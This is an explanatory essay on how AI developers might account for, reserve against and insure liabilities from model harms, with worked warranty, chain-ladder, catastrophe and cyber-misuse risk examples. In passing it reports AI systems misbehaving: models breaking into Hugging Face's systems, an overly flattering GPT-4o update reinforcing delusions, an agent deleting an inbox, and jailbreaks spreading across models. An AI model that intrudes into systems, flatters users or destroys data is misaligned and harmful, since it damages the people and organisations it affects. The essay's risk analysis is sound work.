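The closest thing to a reserve for future problems that accounting rules allow is the liability manufacturers record for warranty repairs. For example, a company might sell 100,000 household robots in its first year, each with a two-year warranty. If it expects 3% to fail and each repair to cost $200, it records a liability of 100,000 × 3% × $200, or $600,000, when it makes the sales.

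During that year, the company repairs 1,000 robots for $200,000. Robots fail faster than expected, so it raises its forecast failure rate for the first batch from 3% to 4%. The total expected repair cost for that batch rises to $800,000, so the company records another $200,000. This yearly correction is called a true-up. In the second year, the company sells 120,000 robots, records $960,000 (120,000 × 4% × $200), and makes 3,500 repairs.

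| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | $0 | $600,000 |
| Added for robots sold | $600,000 | $960,000 |
| Repairs paid for | −$200,000 | −$700,000 |
| True-up | +$200,000 | $0 |
| Closing balance | $600,000 | $860,000 |

Most of these robots break after the company records the cost, so the entry looks like a reserve for the future. Accounting rules allow it because the company has already sold the robots and promised to fix them. The company has also sold many similar robots, so the failure rate of earlier batches is a fair guide to the next. The balance at the end of the second year covers the 4,300 repairs the company still expects on the second batch.

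In a similar calculation in IAS 37, a company would pay 1 million for repairs if all its products had minor defects and 4 million if all had major ones. Experience suggests that 20% will have minor defects and 5% major ones, so the company records 20% of 1 million plus 5% of 4 million, or 400,000.

Some AI promises fit this pattern. Suppose a developer has $50 million of monthly contracts that refund 10% of the fee if the service is down for too long, and it misses the target one month in ten. The expected cost is $500,000 a month. Past outages make that estimate reasonable, although accountants would usually subtract it from revenue instead of calling it a warranty. A promise to redo failed work, made by a firm that sells an AI agent by the task, fits more closely. If the firm completes 2 million tasks, 1% need redoing and each costs $3 to redo, it can record the expected cost of $60,000.

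The copyright indemnity that big developers give business customers resembles a warranty, but American revenue rules treat it differently. They put it under ASC 450, so the developer records a loss only once one is probable and it can estimate the amount. Safety promises are even less like warranties, because a warranty states a remedy, such as a repair, whose cost the seller knows. No developer has a schedule of what it owes if its chatbot encourages a suicide, and an injured person who isn't a customer has no contract with the developer that could include one.

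### Four claims and their entries

Anthropic's copyright settlement is the easiest liability to record, because the company had already downloaded the books and had agreed to pay for them. On 5 September 2025, with a trial due in December, the parties asked the court to approve a deal worth at least $1.5 billion plus interest (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, 2025). Under American rules, a company that offers to settle is presumed to owe at least the amount offered, and withdrawing the offer generally does not remove that presumption. The liability therefore belonged in the 2025 accounts, about ten months before the judge gave final approval. Companies also record a cash settlement for past conduct immediately and in full, even if they pay in instalments.

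Before the offer, the entry could have been much smaller. The low end of the range was about $360 million ($750 for each of the 482,000 books), less than a quarter of the eventual bill.

Anthropic recorded the settlement expense before it had paid all the cash. According to AllMind, it paid $450 million, plus interest, on 19 August 2026. Another $450 million plus interest is due on 25 September 2027 or within 30 days of "a qualifying funding event", whichever comes first. The settlement agreement split the remaining $600 million into two equal payments, one tied to the court's preliminary approval and the other to its final approval. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the Associated Press reported. If the offering meets the agreement's definition of a funding event, the last payment is due in December 2026.

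The company could afford such a sum. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), citing Reuters' account of a draft prospectus, reports an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025 and year-end cash and short-term investments of $20.28 billion. The settlement equals nearly a fifth of that loss and about 7% of those holdings.

Accounting rules generally make companies record probable losses early and uncertain gains late, so the recipients of Anthropic's payment must wait longer to record it than Anthropic does. HarperCollins, a publisher owned by News Corp, is among the recipients. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, points out that News Corp described the timing and amount of any proceeds as uncertain even after the court's preliminary approval.

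Suppose a family sues the example developer for $10 million over a death, and the developer's lawyers see a 40% chance of losing. The developer records nothing. If it then offers $2 million to settle, it normally records at least $2 million. If it loses at trial, the verdict is strong evidence of a liability, but the developer may appeal. It can leave the verdict out of its liabilities only if it has enough evidence to bring the chance of an eventual loss back below "probable". Insurance does not reduce the recorded liability, because the developer still owes the family. The developer accounts for the insurer's share separately.

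If a developer faced a dozen suits, each with a 40% chance of costing it $10 million, its expected cost would be $48 million, but it would record zero if it judged each suit separately. Companies with a long history of similar claims can estimate them as a group, but AI developers have little such history.

The notes to the accounts may not help much. Companies disclose what is material, and Cape Fear Advisors describe materiality as the company's own judgment of what a reasonable investor would find important. A company with $131 billion on hand, as Anthropic had before its share offering, would pay $120 million if it lost all twelve suits, less than 0.1% of that money. On size alone, the company could leave the suits out of the notes, but it would then be ignoring how deaths can affect its reputation and regulation.

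A developer may also have to record a loss before anyone complains. If it discovers in January that its model gave 400 people the wrong drug dose in November, it must ask whether claims are probable and whether it would probably lose them. If so, and if it expects 20 injured users to claim $200,000 each, it records $4 million in its December accounts, provided it has not yet issued them. Insurers call such harm "incurred but not reported." OpenAI faced a similar question when it learned that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Because the intrusion had already happened, OpenAI had to weigh a possible claim without waiting for Hugging Face to bring one.

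AI developers will most often fail the requirement to estimate the loss. Companies that once sold asbestos record liabilities for people who have not yet sued. Some estimate the next 20 years of claims, and the Securities and Exchange Commission's staff have pressed them to explain why they could not look further ahead. They can make these estimates because they typically have years, and sometimes decades, of settlements to work from. If a developer knows its chatbot has harmed some users but cannot estimate how many, it will disclose the problem and record either nothing or a low minimum.

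A developer does not record a liability for a possible future cyberattack by one of its models, or disclose it in the note on contingencies. If it discloses the risk at all, it does so among the risk factors. Anthropic warns in its risk factors, as Nolan reported, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the warning does not change any figure in its accounts. On the day before a $50 billion accident, the example developer's accounts would show $30 billion of assets and no liability for the accident. If the liability was clear and the company had no other cover, its next accounts would show it as insolvent.

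### Keeping money aside without a liability

ASC 450 doesn't stop a company from holding cash and leaves that choice to managers. But if the company fails, victims have to compete with other creditors for the money. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are paid first from that collateral, and ordinary creditors, including people injured by a model, share what remains in proportion to what each is owed.

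Victims may have to compete with larger claims on a failed developer's assets than its balance sheet suggests. Dina reports that about 80% of the $518 billion of computing commitments in Anthropic's draft prospectus either can't be canceled or must be paid whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Companies generally don't record a purchase commitment as a liability until the supplier delivers, though leases can appear sooner. If a developer with such contracts failed, its suppliers would claim damages for breach of contract alongside the victims. For example, if the developer had $10 billion left and owed $2 billion to victims and $38 billion to suppliers, everyone would get 25 cents on the dollar, and the victims would collect $500 million.

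**Restricted cash.** A company reports cash as restricted when a law or contract limits how it can spend it. Victims are protected by the legal arrangement, not by the label on the balance sheet. The company can pledge an account to a representative of the victims, which gives them first claim on it, or move the money into an irrevocable trust, which the company's other creditors normally cannot reach. A board resolution to keep $1 billion for claims does not protect victims, because the next board can cancel it and creditors can ignore it.

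If the failed company had put $1 billion of its $10 billion into such a trust, the victims would collect that $1 billion and a share of the remaining $9 billion, about $1.23 billion in all. The company has to fund the trust while it is financially healthy, because a bankruptcy court can reverse some transfers from the previous two years if the company was insolvent at the time and received too little in return.

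**Earmarked retained earnings.** A board can label part of the company's accumulated profits as unavailable for dividends. American rules allow this as long as the label stays within shareholders' equity and the company does not charge losses against it. The label sets aside no cash and leaves creditors' rights unchanged, so the victims of the failed company would still get 25 cents on the dollar. Many AI developers have no accumulated profits to label. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, according to Dina, although about $34 billion was an accounting charge for the rising value of financing that could convert into shares.

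A **captive insurer** is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. The developer pays it a premium every year, and the captive invests the money and pays covered claims. Deloitte mentions captives as one response to costly or unavailable cover, and they may suit developers whom ordinary insurers are starting to turn away. But a captive does not get around the rule against recording liabilities for future events. When the parent combines the captive's accounts with its own, the premium cancels out and the group records no liability until harm occurs.

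The benefit of a captive is that it is legally separate from its parent, with its own regulator and creditors. If the parent fails, its creditors can generally take only the shares in the captive, which are worth what is left after the captive meets its own obligations. That protection is weak if the captive has lent the premiums back to the parent, as some do, because its main asset is then a claim on a bankrupt company. A captive is also limited by its funding. If the example developer paid it $500 million a year, the captive would have about $5 billion after ten years without a claim, a tenth of the harm in the $50 billion accident.

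Chatwell, a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI, proposes treating AI companies somewhat like banks. In a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, Chatwell suggests that developers hold capital in proportion to the risk that their models pursue aims the developers did not intend (misalignment). The illustrative rates are 1% to 3% of the revenue from a model's use for a narrow system with formal proofs covering more than 80% of its outputs, 5% to 10% for an audited general model, and 20% to 35% or more for a powerful system whose reasoning nobody can verify.

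Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion, a margin of 11%. If all of that revenue counted, the middle rates would come to between $0.8 billion and $1.7 billion for the quarter, and the top rates to between $3.4 billion and $5.9 billion, well above the operating profit. Chatwell wants the cost to be large so that investors mark down companies with risky models, giving those companies a reason to make the models safer.

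A commenter objected that banks hold capital because their lending directly exposes the economy to financial risk, whereas the financial damage from AI would be indirect. The commenter added that the people most worried about misalignment fear extinction more than financial losses. Chatwell conceded that the non-financial risks matter more, but answered that the financial side is the one policymakers can control. On this view, fines would work less well because companies would not set money aside for them when doing so lowers shareholder returns.

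A bank's capital requirement sets the minimum share of its funding that must come from shareholders, so that they absorb losses before depositors do. The bank may lend that money out, although Chatwell describes banks as placing it at the central bank in case a risk goes wrong. A similar rule for AI developers would make every creditor somewhat safer, but it would not by itself set aside cash that suppliers and lenders couldn't claim, or give injured people priority over other creditors. To protect injured people, the rule would also have to require a trust or a pledged account.

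Basing the buffer on revenue raises another problem, because a developer would hold no buffer for copies of its published models that other people run. A buffer that tracked harm would have to be based on an estimate of that harm.

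## Estimating the harm a deployed model will cause

To forecast what an insurer will pay out, actuaries multiply the number of claims they expect (the frequency) by the average cost of a claim (the severity). If an insurer covers 10,000 drivers, 5% of them crash in a year and an average crash costs $8,000, it expects to pay 500 × $8,000, or $4 million. Actuaries estimate the two numbers separately because they can move in opposite directions. A new AI model might make fewer mistakes than the old one and still cost its developer more, because users trust it with bigger decisions.

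### Claims that have not arrived yet

A motor insurer hears about most crashes within days, but an AI developer may wait months or years to hear about a harm, because an injured user has to notice it, connect it to the model and find a lawyer. Insurers often use the chain-ladder method to estimate harm that has been incurred but not reported. The method assumes that new claims will build up at the same pace as old ones did.

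Suppose the example developer with $30 billion of assets releases new models every quarter. At the end of the year, it counts its routine claims, grouped by the quarter in which it released the model responsible. Each row shows a running total of claims.

| Models released in | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 22 | 52 | 64 | 72 |
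| Second quarter | 25 | 58 | 79 | |
| Third quarter | 38 | 94 | | |
| Fourth quarter | 29 | | | |

Models from the first three quarters had drawn 85 claims after three months and 204 after six, or 2.4 times as many. Claims against models from the first two quarters rose from 110 at six months to 143 at nine, a factor of 1.3. Claims against the first quarter's models rose from 64 at nine months to 72 at twelve, a factor of 1.125.

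The actuary fills the empty cells by applying these factors. The fourth quarter's models have 29 claims so far, with three steps left, so the forecast is 29 × 2.4 × 1.3 × 1.125, or about 102. The same method gives 137 for the third quarter and 89 for the second. Adding the first quarter's 72 claims brings the total to 400, of which the developer has received 274. At $250,000 each, the 126 claims still to come would cost $31.5 million.

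The table groups claims by the model's release date, so some of the missing 126 claims will come from injuries that have not happened yet. Insurers normally group claims by date of injury, which excludes future injuries and comes closer to what accounting rules let a company record. Release dates work better for sizing a set-aside fund, because the fund must also pay for injuries that this year's models cause next year.

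The table stops at twelve months, so it leaves out later claims. If those added 25%, the total would be 500. Insurers estimate late claims from old policies on which nearly all claims have arrived, but AI developers have no comparable record. ChatGPT has been public for only four years, while the EU's revised Product Liability Directive generally allows claims for ten.

Claims that arrive in batches also distort chain ladder forecasts. In one week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages. If a batch of 13 claims were in the fourth quarter's row, the chain ladder would multiply it like any other claims and raise the forecast by about 45 claims, even if no more were coming.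 A careful actuary would remove the batch and estimate it separately.

### The example developer's $900 million

Suppose the example developer also expects two large lawsuits a year, costing an average of $150 million each. Its expected yearly loss then includes $300 million from these lawsuits and $500 million from the assumed 1% yearly chance of a $50 billion catastrophe.

| Kind of loss | Expected number a year | Average cost | Expected cost a year |
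|---|---|---|---|
| Routine claims | 400 | $250,000 | $100 million |
| Large suits | 2 | $150 million | $300 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.01 | $50 billion | $500 million |
| Total | | | $900 million |

Few years would come close to this average. In 99 years out of 100 the developer would pay roughly $400 million, and in the other year it would owe more than $50 billion. A $900 million fund would cover a typical year twice over but only about 1.8% of the catastrophe. The average is therefore a reasonable starting point for a yearly insurance premium but a poor guide to how much money to hold.

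The number of large suits also varies a good deal from year to year. If they arrive independently at an average of two a year, about one year in 19 will have five or more. A fund that could pay for four, enough for most years, would need $600 million, twice the expected annual cost.

The total depends heavily on the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody knows.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected cost of catastrophe | Total expected loss |
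|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 million | $450 million |
| 1% | $500 million | $900 million |
| 5% | $2.5 billion | $2.9 billion |

A few years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the yearly chance of one is below 5%. Even if the chance were 5%, a developer would get through four years without a catastrophe 81% of the time. Ruling out a 5% chance with 95% confidence would take 59 years without one, and the models would have changed greatly long before then. By comparison, doubling the average routine claim to $500,000 would add only $100 million to the total. An auditor with limited time should therefore spend most of it checking the catastrophe figure.

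### What the records show

Public data can help estimate routine claims and, less reliably, large suits. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, reports that American consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from 2024. CSIS puts growth in generative-AI suits over the same period at 137%, using data from Testudo, which specialises in insuring AI. The consulting firm J.S. Held counts far fewer, with 468 disputes in all and 115 filed in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *J.S. Held Adds 42 AI Disputes as Scrutiny Extends to Corporate Oversight* (2026). Trackers evidently disagree about what counts as an AI lawsuit, so a developer that took its claim frequency from one of them could be off by several times.

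Incident databases record harms that never reach a court. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Human editors check each entry, which keeps the quality high but slows additions, and coverage favors English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's automated monitor, which scans news in many languages, logged 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

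Neither database lists claims against developers. Stanford HAI describes incidents in which fraudsters used deepfake videos to pose as the Chinese actor Jin Dong, and scammers cloned the website of Joann Fabrics, a bankrupt American retailer. The victims of such frauds would struggle to prove which model the criminals used, let alone that its developer was careless.

Data on costs is scarcer still. Public databases rarely if ever record what an incident cost, as Trout and colleagues point out, and many suits end in private settlements months or years later. The known figures vary widely. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger CAD 812 because its chatbot had invented a refund policy. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books cost $1.5 billion. In between, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google, alleging that false statements in Google's AI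 search results cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

With a spread like that, one claim can make up most of the average. If a developer had 999 claims at $250,000 and one at $1.5 billion, its average claim would be $1.75 million, seven times the typical one. Actuaries therefore estimate large losses separately, as the example developer does. But they need more than a handful of large losses to do it well, and nobody has that many for AI.

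Past claim counts are a less useful guide to the future when use is growing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and employs Trout, built one index of AI incidents and another of AI use. Each year from 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled while use grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 56% a year, or 80% over the two years. If the example developer followed that pattern, each use of its models would become less than half as likely to cause a routine claim, but its claims would still rise from 400 to 800 in the next year and cost $200 million. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions. They also think the worst single incidents are becoming more expensive, which would raise the average cost per incident even as the rate fell.

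### The Berliner test

Insurers have a standard checklist, published by Berliner in 1982, for deciding whether they can cover a risk. Several of its nine criteria concern whether anyone can estimate the loss. The Geneva Association (2025), an international association of insurers, applied the checklist to generative AI.

| Criterion | The Geneva Association's concern about generative AI |
|---|---|
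| Randomness of losses | Without systematic validation, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
| Average loss | Misinformation, fines and reputational damage can be expensive |
| Loss frequency | Data are limited now, but there should be enough losses in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to check how a customer manages its AI |
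| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty raises prices, perhaps beyond what small firms can afford |
| Coverage limits | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Harmful or biased content may conflict with social norms |
| Legal permissibility | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

The summary of the Geneva Association's report identifies maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry, all actuarial criteria, as the worst problems. CSIS, describing the same assessment, lists loss frequency instead of average loss, but the original is the better source. The difference matters for a reserve because low frequency will stop being a problem with time, while a very large average loss may not.

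The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion. The ratings also describe the position of an outside insurer. A developer estimating its own losses has much less of an information asymmetry to overcome, because it knows which safeguards it runs, how many people use the model and what its internal tests found. The asymmetry remains a problem if a regulator has to rely on the developer's figure, since the developer may have reasons to distort it. The maximum possible loss is as hard for the developer to estimate as for anyone else.

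Treating all AI harm as one risk also makes it look less manageable than it is. A whitepaper from Privcore, an Australian consultancy, sorts generative-AI harms into four categories by the number, size and correlation of claims. Only the category with many large, strongly correlated claims may fail Berliner's test. The example developer's 400 routine claims would probably pass, but its catastrophe would not.

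### Substitutes for a loss history

Cyber insurers began selling cover before they had much claims data. Zhu (2026) writes in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that they relied instead on scenarios, catastrophe models and measures of each customer's exposure, and expects insurers of AI agents to do the same. Trout and colleagues' formula for this multiplies severity by the probability of a failure and the amount of use.

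One proposal is to measure how much each customer uses the model, for example by counting requests, because revenue and headcount are crude proxies. It suggests estimating the probability of harm with performance evaluations, which put the system through simulated versions of its normal work and count the failures. It bases severity on the cost of similar harm without AI, since a defamatory sentence or a data breach costs much the same whether or not AI caused it. It also includes red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system, to find out how bad a failure could get.

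Suppose a customer-service agent handles 5 million requests a year, and evaluations show that it makes a costly error once in 10,000 requests. If such an error costs $2,000 when a human employee makes it, the expected loss is 500 × $2,000, or $1 million a year. Testers then find that a well-worded message can get the agent to export the entire customer database. The evaluations would have missed this because ordinary customers don't try it. The estimate should now include the cost of a full data breach and a guess at how often someone will attempt one.

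This approach improves on claims data by measuring the current version of the particular system, including its safeguards. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so claims data from two years ago comes from a very different product.

However, evaluations can be a poor guide to real losses. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argues that standard benchmarks are "not designed to predict real-world loss", according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). Developers increasingly train models on material from the benchmarks, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Many leading models score near the top of the older benchmarks, so the scores no longer distinguish a risky system from a safe one. The criticism applies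 mainly to general benchmarks. A test that imitates a specific customer's work avoids some of these problems, but it covers only the situations its designers thought of.

The harm a model causes can depend as much on the authority a customer gives it as on the model itself. Zhu argues that autonomy raises both the number and size of claims, and ranks systems from chatbots that only give advice, to agents that act after a human approves, to agents that act alone, to machines that act in the physical world. A developer could apply a separate failure rate and cost to each level, but the records may not be detailed enough to check the result. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* (Li 2026), written by an actuary for the Casualty Actuarial Society, describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, and an agent may act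 differently the next time it gets the same instruction.

As claims come in, a developer can combine them with its test results, a method actuaries call credibility weighting. If evaluations predicted 300 claims, the developer received 500, and the actuary gives the claims received a weight of 40%, the new estimate is 0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × 300, or 380. That weight grows as claims accumulate. This should produce a usable estimate for routine claims within a few years, but it will not help with catastrophes, because the first one may ruin the developer.

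The best available way to estimate the harm from a catastrophe is to compare it with past disasters. Trout and colleagues put American losses at tens of billions of dollars from the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, about $150 billion from the attacks of 11 September 2001, and about $20 trillion from COVID-19. The example developer's $50 billion is therefore on the scale of a very bad software outage. It is a plausible figure for a failure of widely used AI agents but much too small for a model that helped someone start an epidemic.

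Trout and colleagues argue that insurers can price a new technology with very little data. They cite nuclear power, whose accident risk insurers were already rating with remarkable accuracy in the 1970s. Those insurers had engineers inspecting a small number of plants that changed slowly. Trout and colleagues estimate that a nuclear plant takes about 50 years to go from development through operation to lessons learned, while an AI agent takes about eight months. AI insurers will therefore get feedback much sooner, but what they learn will also go out of date much more quickly.

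### Risk models that produce dollar figures

Companies can already express their cyber risk as an expected yearly loss in dollars. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes FAIR, a framework that does this by breaking the risk into factors and running thousands of random simulations over them. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, has extended the idea to the harm that AI adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, including phishing, ransomware and espionage.

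Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each launches per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. An attack succeeds only if every step works, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step. Suppose 100 criminal groups each launch 10 attacks a year. Each attack has a 50% chance of breaking in, then a 60% chance of spreading through the network, then a 40% chance of extracting a payment, for an overall chance of 12%. If each successful attack does $100,000 of damage, the expected yearly loss is $12 million.

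Suppose AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attacks to 15, the three chances to 60%, 70% and 50%, and the damage to $120,000. Each attack's chance of success is now 21%, and the yearly loss is about $45 million, almost four times as much, although no factor has doubled. Small errors in several factors multiply in the same way, which is the main weakness of such models.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor without AI, from threat reports and past cases. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again, following the Delphi method. To get more estimates, the researchers also prompted language models to act as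 experts. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew random values from each expert's stated range to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

With the AI available in October 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing. They fell in the other two, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates. Such ranges leave out the rare, very expensive attacks that raise the average, so part of the fall may come from the method.

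Human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, differing by 6% on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the model multiplies the estimates together, and could make the human estimate of the increase in risk more than ten times the simulated one. The human experts also disagreed with each other. One gave a figure with AI help that was a third of the figure without it, apparently after ignoring the starting value. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

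The results also became outdated quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The researchers also estimated losses for an AI that could solve every task they had chosen from the two benchmarks, and that higher estimate is probably more accurate now.

Some researchers doubt that this kind of modelling suits AI. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports Dobbe's objection that it suits random faults in components, whereas AI failures come from complicated interactions between people, institutions and software. The paper replies that the same is true of every complex engineered system that people work with. The reply is partly fair, since engineers do use such models for nuclear plants. But engineers can estimate how often a valve fails by testing it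 thousands of times, and no similar test can estimate how likely a criminal gang is to start using a chatbot.

SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a general method intended to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. SaferAI has tested it mostly on cyberattacks, where past losses provide a starting point. For a reserve, the useful output of such models is the list of assumptions. If one expert thinks AI will double the number of ransomware groups and another expects a tenfold increase, a regulator can at least see why their estimates differ and look for evidence on that assumption.

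### When one model fails for many customers

Averages are a good guide to a year's total claims when the claims are independent. Suppose the example developer has 10,000 business customers, and each has a 4% chance a year of a $250,000 claim. The developer expects 400 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, $110 million would cover the total in about 98 years out of 100.

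Now suppose the claims all come from one shared flaw, which has a 4% chance of appearing in any year and affects every customer at once. The expected cost is still $100 million, but the developer pays nothing in 96 years out of 100 and owes $2.5 billion in each of the other four. The $110 million would cover only 4.4% of that. The frequency and severity are the same in both cases, so reporting only those two numbers would hide the difference.

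*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that ordinary insurance fails for shared models because when a widely used model breaks, every business relying on it has grounds for a claim at once. A premium that covered the worst case would be higher than customers would plausibly pay. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) adds a separate term to the expected loss, equal to the probability of a system-wide failure times the number of users times the average loss per user. This makes the shared risk explicit, but someone still has to estimate the probability.

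A developer is more exposed than an insurer to many losses at once, because all of its customers may be using the same few models. An insurer can spread its business across many companies and kinds of risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of deployments, according to figures that Trout and colleagues cite. In 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o so flattering that it reinforced some users' delusions. The company reversed the update after a week, but by then it had reached a great many people.

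A single flaw can also affect more than one developer. Researchers have demonstrated jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) that work on models from several companies, and malicious instructions that copy themselves from one agent to another. Large groups of agents may fail together in ways that none of them would alone, as trading programs have done in stock-market crashes. So far the AI cases have been demonstrations or brief oddities, and none has caused a major loss. If such an attack did cause one, several developers might need their reserves in the same month.

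There are reasons to assume that a shared flaw will usually affect only some customers for a short time. Developers offer several families of models that tend to fail in different ways, and many businesses keep a second provider ready in case the first goes down. Developers also patch flaws quickly and replace much of their technology every few months, so a hidden defect may not go on injuring people for decades, as asbestos did. These features of the industry do less to limit irreversible losses, such as money sent or files deleted within the first hour.

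Claims can become correlated without any technical failure. If a high court ruled that a chatbot is a product, everyone a chatbot had already injured would immediately have a stronger case. Trout and colleagues write that the American liability insurance market nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because courts expanded liability in ways insurers had not predicted. A chain-ladder forecast made before such a ruling would be too low for every release quarter.

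### Harm done and harm charged to the developer

Much of the harm that models cause never leads to a compensation claim. Suppose a developer's models harm 10,000 people in a year, at $100,000 each, or $1 billion in total. Perhaps a quarter of them realise that a model was involved. One in five of those claims compensation, and 40% of the 500 claims succeed or settle. The developer pays 200 people a total of $20 million, or 2% of the harm. These proportions are invented, but *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* uses a similar calculation to turn a benchmark failure rate into a yearly legal liability, multiplying the rate by how often the situation arises, how likely someone is to enforce the law, the size of the platform and the damages the law allows.

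People often miss the harm because, as Trout and colleagues explain, a faulty agent may keep running normally while it produces plausible but wrong results. Even a victim who notices may not be able to prove the cause, as Hugging Face found after its break-in. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* therefore subtracts from its estimate a discount for losses that are hard to trace to the AI, as well as the part that falls below an insurance deductible or above its limit. This gives an insurer an accurate price, but if a compulsory reserve were set the same way, a developer that kept worse records would, perversely, appear to need less money.

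Some harms have no legal claimant. If cheap AI text makes the news less trustworthy, or a model helps foreign governments mislead voters, the loss is spread across too many people for anyone to sue over it. Incident databases often include such harms, which is another reason not to treat their counts as forecasts of claims. In the cyberattack example, AI added about $33 million a year in losses, but criminals caused them directly, so a developer might owe nothing unless courts decided that it should have prevented the misuse.

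A developer occasionally has to pay more than the cost of the harm its model caused. An author can collect the minimum damages set by copyright law without proving any loss. Courts can add punitive damages, and state attorneys general can seek civil penalties under consumer-protection laws.

For the example developer, the difference mostly affects the expected legal cost of catastrophes. The $900 million total applies if the developer would owe the full $50 billion for a catastrophe. If courts required proof of carelessness and found it in only half of such disasters, the expected legal cost of catastrophes would fall from $500 million to $250 million a year, and the total would fall to $650 million. The expected harm would not change, and people outside the company would bear the other $250 million a year.

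## Buying insurance and selling catastrophe bonds

The example developer can pay routine claims and large suits itself, but not a $50 billion catastrophe. Insurers or investors in catastrophe bonds would cover part of that loss in return for a yearly payment. As of the end of 2026, insurers sell developers very little of this cover, and catastrophe bonds for AI remain a proposal.

### What insurers sell in late 2026

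Most business insurance policies in force don't mention AI, because insurers settled the wording before companies used AI widely. Insurers call this "silent" cover, which Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* defines as risk that a policy neither expressly includes nor excludes. Trout and colleagues, a coalition of insurers, brokers and researchers led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), estimate that silent cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Insurers had taken on that risk without charging for it.

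AIUC sells the explicit cover that would replace silent cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some industry figures consider the coalition's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. The 90% figure is also only a share, so it doesn't measure how much money insurers could lose.

Silent cover is unreliable for the customer too. According to CSIS, a Delaware judge ruled in February 2026 that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction. The claimants alleged negligent design, which people can also allege against the maker of a chatbot. Similarly, a cyber policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue AI agent does.

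Insurers are now excluding AI from ordinary policies. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests. Most filings use three templates from the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording and is drafting further exclusions for AI agents. W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote its own exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentions AI in the complaint.

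An insurer that files an AI exclusion does not have to use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to do so. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A month later, Lucas (2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*) described exclusions spreading through general liability and professional policies, and told brokers that most of their clients had not checked their cover.

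An exclusion can remove the insurance cover that would have paid out for a user's death. The Geneva Association's report, which CSIS reproduces in part, compared 14 AI risks with eight kinds of corporate insurance. Buyers could get full cover for 13 of the 112 combinations and limited cover for nine. Bodily injury and property damage from a defective AI product were among the few risks that insurers still covered. Exclusions also affect developers indirectly. A business whose own insurer refuses a claim has more reason to sue the developer, although the liability cap in its contract usually means it can recover little.

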